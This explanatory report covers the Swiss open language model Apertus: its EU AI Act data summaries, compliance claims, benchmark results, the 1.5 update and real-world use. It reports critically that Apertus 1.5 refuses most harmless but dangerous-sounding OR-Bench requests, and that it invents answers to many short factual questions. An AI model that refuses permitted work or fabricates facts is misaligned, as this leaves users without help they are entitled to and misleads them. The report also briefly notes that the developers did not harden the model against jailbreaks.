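In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) called the Swiss summary a role model. A month later the lab gave the summary for Apertus 1.5 only 54.2% and 61.0%. According to the lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the new document largely meets the old standard, except that the provider ticked "yes" to having used crawlers and gave no details. The crawler section accounts for 46 of the 242 points on the lab's checklist, so this one answer lowered the scores substantially. The "yes" may refer to downloading images from their web addresses, in which case a few added paragraphs would recover most of the lost points.

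The list of datasets has a smaller flaw. According to the summary, the team excluded all "sharealike" data, which people may reuse only if they release the result on the same terms. But the list gives both a sharealike licence and an ordinary one for the People's Speech audio collection, without specifying which part the team used.

Even the lower grade is about average. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades measure how informative a summary is, not whether the provider obeyed the law, and the lab has no official role in enforcing it.

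### Who says that Apertus complies

Sources differ in how strongly they claim compliance. The EPFL AI Center wrote at launch that the developers had built Apertus with "due consideration" to the Act's transparency obligations and to Swiss data protection and copyright law. The technical report says the team designed its filtering to produce models that "comply with data provisions" of the Act. Both describe an aim, whereas Swisstech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*, citing the developers, called Apertus the first major model to comply with the transparency requirements.

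Schlag (2026) makes the boldest comparison. Its table gives Apertus a tick for "EU AI Act Art 53 compliance" and gives Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series a cross. The crosses are fair for new models without a summary, but harder to justify for GPT-4 and other models released before August 2025, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

The project has since toned down its advertising. In June 2026 its home page described Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the heading in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* was "Responsible at Scale", and the text beneath it no longer mentioned the Act. The Initiative gave no reason there for the change. The newer wording is easier to defend because it describes what the team did without drawing a legal conclusion.

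No authority has publicly assessed Apertus. The Act does not require regulators to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so any provider's claim to comply is its own judgement until the AI Office investigates. For Swiss law, Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer readers to a legal analysis of AI training by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. The project lists both lawyers as advisers, so their analysis is not an independent check.

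A compliant model does not make every product built on it compliant. A company that turns Apertus into a chatbot has to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and one that uses it to screen job applicants takes on the Act's much heavier duties for high-risk systems. The developers also leave much of the safety work to these companies, warning that the original models can produce false or toxic text and need "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing" before deployment. They did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, because anyone with the weights can train the restrictions away. Whoever runs the model has to add that protection, as the Inference Utility does with Amazon's filter. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, anyone who significantly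 modifies a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the data they added.

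## How well Apertus performs

### The makers' tests in 2025

The Apertus team tested its models in 2025 on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, and ran other open models through the same software. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the pretrained 70B model averaged 67.5% on general language understanding, about the same as the 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released the year before. Apertus also had the highest score in the comparison, 69.8%, on XCOPA, a test in 11 languages. XCOPA describes an event and asks which of two causes or effects is more plausible, so guessing would score 50%.

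Apertus did worse on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, the pretrained 70B model scored 65.2%, against 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The gap was wider still on tests of coding and maths, including HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python functions that a program then runs, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

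The averages for the instruction-tuned models, in percent, were:

| Group of tests | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 68.4 |
| Coding and maths | 54.4 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 74.3 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 58.8 | 83.8 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 69.6 |
| Tests not used during development | 51.4 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 65.8 |

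The technical report's own tables do not support its claim that Apertus is "the leading fully open LLM today". OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model with less than half as many parameters, beat Apertus 70B on four of the five averages. In coding and maths, even SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, did better than Apertus, with 58.5%. Apertus did lead the fully open models in cultural knowledge and on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages, so the report could fairly have called it the leading fully open multilingual model.

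At launch, Joshua Tan of the Inference Utility instead called Apertus "the leading public AI model", using "public" to mean built by public institutions for the public interest. This claim is easier to defend because it excludes OLMo, whose maker, AI2, is a private nonprofit. Apertus beat the EU-funded EuroLLM on all five averages, but Apertus had three times as many parameters and led by only 1.4 points in coding and maths.

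The team also wrote SwitzerlandQA, a test of knowledge about Switzerland. The instruction-tuned 70B Apertus model scored 67.2%, the best result among fully open models. Llama 3.3 70B, an American model trained without any special attention to Switzerland, scored 74.3%.

Apertus had a clear advantage in Romansh. In the 2025 test, models translated between German and the six written varieties of the language. In a later test of translation from German, Xu and colleagues scored the output with ChrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The original 8B model scored between 42.6 and 56.0, depending on the variety. In all six varieties, it scored higher than Google's newer Gemma 4 31B, which is about four times as large. The Romansh examples used in instruction tuning probably explain much of this lead, since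 few other developers have collected any.

### Why the large model was not much better than the small one

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters usually improves a model a great deal. Llama 3.1's average score on the factual knowledge tests rose 13.5 points, from 53.2% to 66.7%. Apertus's average rose only 2 points, from 56.9% to 58.9%, and its pretrained 70B model did slightly worse than the 8B on SwitzerlandQA.

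Later trials supported the developers' suspicion that they had set the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, too low. When the team resumed training for Apertus 1.5, it compared several peak learning rates and found that twice the original rate worked better. Xu and colleagues conclude that the original was "likely too small".

Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the weak coding and maths results to a missing training step. Unlike most competing models, Apertus had not gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which a program checks the model's attempts and training makes successful ones more likely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained Apertus 1.5 70B was already much better at these tasks before any reinforcement learning. Its average for reasoning, maths and code rose from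 42.6% to 58.3%. The team had raised the share of maths and code to about 41% of the text in the last main stage of pretraining, from 15% in the earlier ones, and had mixed in some instruction data. The original model's weakness seems to have come as much from a lack of such data as from the lack of reinforcement learning.

### Early outside judgements

Reviewers mostly agreed with the benchmarks. heise online's *Apertus tested* placed Apertus alongside Olmo and SmolLM among the few models whose makers publish everything, but noted that the technical report already indicated that the model could not compete with the state of the art.

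Some users were harsher, and Swissinfo quotes complaints from the first weeks that the model was "unusable" and could not answer even basic questions. Companies went on to use the model, so "unusable" was an exaggeration, but the benchmarks had missed a real fault. According to Xu and colleagues, user reports about the first version centred on output degenerating in long conversations, particularly when the user switched languages. The team has since added an automatic check for repetitive text.

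Swissinfo also fact-checked the claim that Apertus speaks more than 1,800 languages. The makers' own 2025 benchmarks covered 94 languages, too few to test the claim. Xu and colleagues say they have not evaluated quality in the many smaller languages.

In December 2025, Swissinfo tested Apertus and concluded that it was biased, like other AI models. The developers measure bias with BBQ, a set of English questions about social groups in which stereotypes point to the wrong answer. The original 70B model scored 68.6% and Apertus 1.5 scored 80.5%, better than Llama 3.3 70B at 72.0%. But the share of toxic output rose from 3.7% to 7.0% in a test that prompts models to continue text in many languages, so the improvement in English may not carry over to other languages.

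A comparison on a Singapore Ministry of Education site, iwant2study's *Apertus vs GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, described Apertus as aiming for "LLaMA-3-era" performance with complete transparency. The reviewer used the Inference Utility's chat page, where Apertus's code kept stopping at the same point. This may not reflect the model's ability, because a reply-length limit set by the host would have the same effect. Running the same prompt on another host would have shown whether the model or the host was the cause.

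### A foundation or a rival to ChatGPT

The developers tell disappointed users that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Swissinfo that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt, not a finished product. Schlag says much the same in the EPFL AI Center's announcement of Apertus 1.5.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who expected a polished assistant. ChatGPT is a whole product, with web search and other software around the model, and OpenAI has far more money to spend on it. But the reply does not address the comparisons in the tables above. Llama, Qwen and OLMo are also models that others can download and adapt, and a developer choosing a foundation has good reason to prefer one that is better at maths. The institutions also invited the public to chat with Apertus on launch day, so it is understandable that people judged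 it as a chatbot.

### What Apertus 1.5 added

The July 2026 update trained the original models further, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B and 2 trillion for the 70B. The team had planned to train the 70B on twice as many, but stopped early to free the computers for the next Apertus.

Apertus 1.5 can also take in images and sound, though it replies only in text. A separate program divides a picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each with one of 131,072 tokens, which the model processes like words. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400. The new models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The team also added reinforcement learning, which the first version lacked.

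Xu and colleagues compared the result to current open models, with thinking switched off. Of the competitors in this selection, OLMo 3.1 and K2-V2 are fully open, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems.

| Test (%) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
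|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Global-MMLU (many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2025. The original 70B model scored 73.0% on HumanEval then and 46.6% here, because the older test counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked, while the newer one allows only one attempt.

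The update nearly doubled the MATH score and brought instruction following close to the best open models. The 8B did even better for its size, scoring 87.1% on IFEval, higher than every other model of its class in the comparison, including Qwen3.5 9B with 84.3%. But competing models had also improved. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with less than half as many parameters, beat Apertus 1.5 70B on every test in the table. K2-V2 beat it on every test except IFEval, even on the questions about Switzerland.

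Thinking mode improves Apertus's math scores, but not enough to catch up with OLMo 3.1 32B. It raises the 8B model from 51.2% to 71.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, and the 70B from 64.0% to 73.6%. On AIME 2025, a harder contest for American school students, the 70B reaches only 21.7%, while OLMo's thinking version reaches 78.8%.

The 70B model is little better than the 8B at understanding images, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the 70B's shortened training and inherited low learning rate. The 8B reads documents well for a fully open model. It scores 84.8% on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned pages, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL 8B scores 95.7%.

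### Where the update made things worse

Apertus 1.5 is less reliable than its predecessor on some simple factual questions. On a set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the 70B model answered 23.3% correctly, down from 27.4%, and made something up for 59.6%, up from 54.0%. However, it became better at recognizing questions about things that don't exist, and declined to answer 87.9% of them, up from 61.5%.

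Apertus also became more cautious. OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 70B model refused 2.9% of the requests in the hardest part of the test after instruction tuning and 67.6% by the end of training. The 8B model's rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the true rate of needless refusals is lower, but few developers would want an increase this large.

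Results varied by language. Romansh improved greatly. Bilingual annotators, who did not know which model had produced which text, rated the 8B's translations into the Sursilvan variety at 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8. EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5. Some annotators had also helped write the report, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Translations into the Swiss German dialects of Bern and St. Gallen stayed poor, at 34.2 and 28.3.

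The 8B model got worse at translating English into several languages from outside Switzerland. Its ChrF score fell from 60.2 to 47.5 for Filipino, from 53.2 to 47.5 for Tanzanian Swahili, and from 54.9 to 8.2 for Serbian in Cyrillic script. One possible cause of the Serbian drop is that the model now writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which would share almost no characters with the reference. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the Serbian result, but a drop this large deserves an explanation, since the project presents multilingual coverage as its main strength.

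### Liip's test in Zurich

The most detailed outside test comes from Liip (2026), which runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich from official documents. Liip runs one version on Apertus and another on an OpenAI model. In August 2026 one person asked both versions the same 20 questions, and Liip's software scored each answer from 1 (wrong or refused) to 6 (excellent).

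Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70, up from 4.40 for the first version. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, averaged 5.15. Luna won six questions, Apertus won two, and they tied on the rest. The number of good answers from Apertus (those scoring above 3) rose from 13 to 15 out of 20, but the number scoring above 2 fell from 20 to 17. When asked who the mayor was, the first version named the previous mayor, while Apertus 1.5 said that the documents did not contain the name. Liip counts the newer version's response as honesty, and here a refusal is better than a wrong name. The response also fits the increase in refusals that the makers measured.

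Twenty questions are too few for a precise comparison. On "Wer bist du?" (Who are you?), Luna scored 1 and Apertus scored 6. Leaving out that question widens the gap between them from 0.45 points to 0.74.

Liip's data from real users is stronger evidence of improvement. The share of good answers rose from 40.2% with the first version (1,466 answers) to 59.2% with Apertus 1.5 (287 answers). The users and their questions differed between the two periods, but a 19-point rise is well beyond chance. Luna reached 86.6%. The faithfulness score, which measures how well an answer sticks to its sources, rose only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56, while Luna scored 0.84.

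Some of the remaining gap comes from the software around the model. The Apertus version uses a different search component, which ranks statistics from 2010 to 2013 above current population figures. Apertus also gets half as much source text per question, because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's and Liip wanted to keep the costs similar. Because Liip compared two whole systems, its test can't show how Apertus would do with Luna's search results. The price difference still matters to a city choosing a chatbot. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in a client project.

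### Who uses it

Apertus had more than four million downloads from Hugging Face by September 2026, according to Swissinfo. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer's automated system may fetch the same model many times. Lavrovsky's other figures, at least 70 external deployments and over a hundred adapted versions, are more informative. Both are minimums, because anyone can run the model without telling its makers.

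The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot easily send them to a commercial provider. Apertus suits this work well because translation is one of its strengths and the canton can run it on its own machines. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour uses a locally hosted copy to prepare political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical AI.

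The Ticino company Artificialy, which builds AI systems for clients, often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. The company has a commercial interest in the model, but Federico Magnolfi, who heads its language work, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Damiano Binaghi, another manager there, says that Apertus 1.5 still trails other open-weight models in agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in several steps by itself. According to the technical report, the models cannot call tools while in thinking mode, and the team did not design their training for agentic use.

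### The price of open data

Binaghi and AI Singapore's Leslie Teo both told Swissinfo that openness somewhat reduces a model's quality. A developer that publishes all its sources cannot use licensed or undisclosed collections, and the Apertus team also removes the text of websites that object to AI crawlers.

The Swiss data rules did lower performance, but they probably explain only a small part of the gap. The team removed less than a tenth of the text because of websites' objections. K2-V2, which is also fully open and has the same number of parameters, scores 72.4% on MATH against 52.9% for Apertus 1.5. Its makers may have followed looser rules about which data to use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Swiss rules, but it shows that a developer can publish everything and still build a much stronger model. The learning rate, the shortage of maths and code in the first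 version and the shortened second run were separate from openness, and the team can correct them.

Doing so will take more computing time. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about that allocation. Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027, according to the roadmap. Xu and colleagues say that two of their first priorities for the next generation are to stop the model from inventing answers to short factual questions and to let it use tools while thinking.
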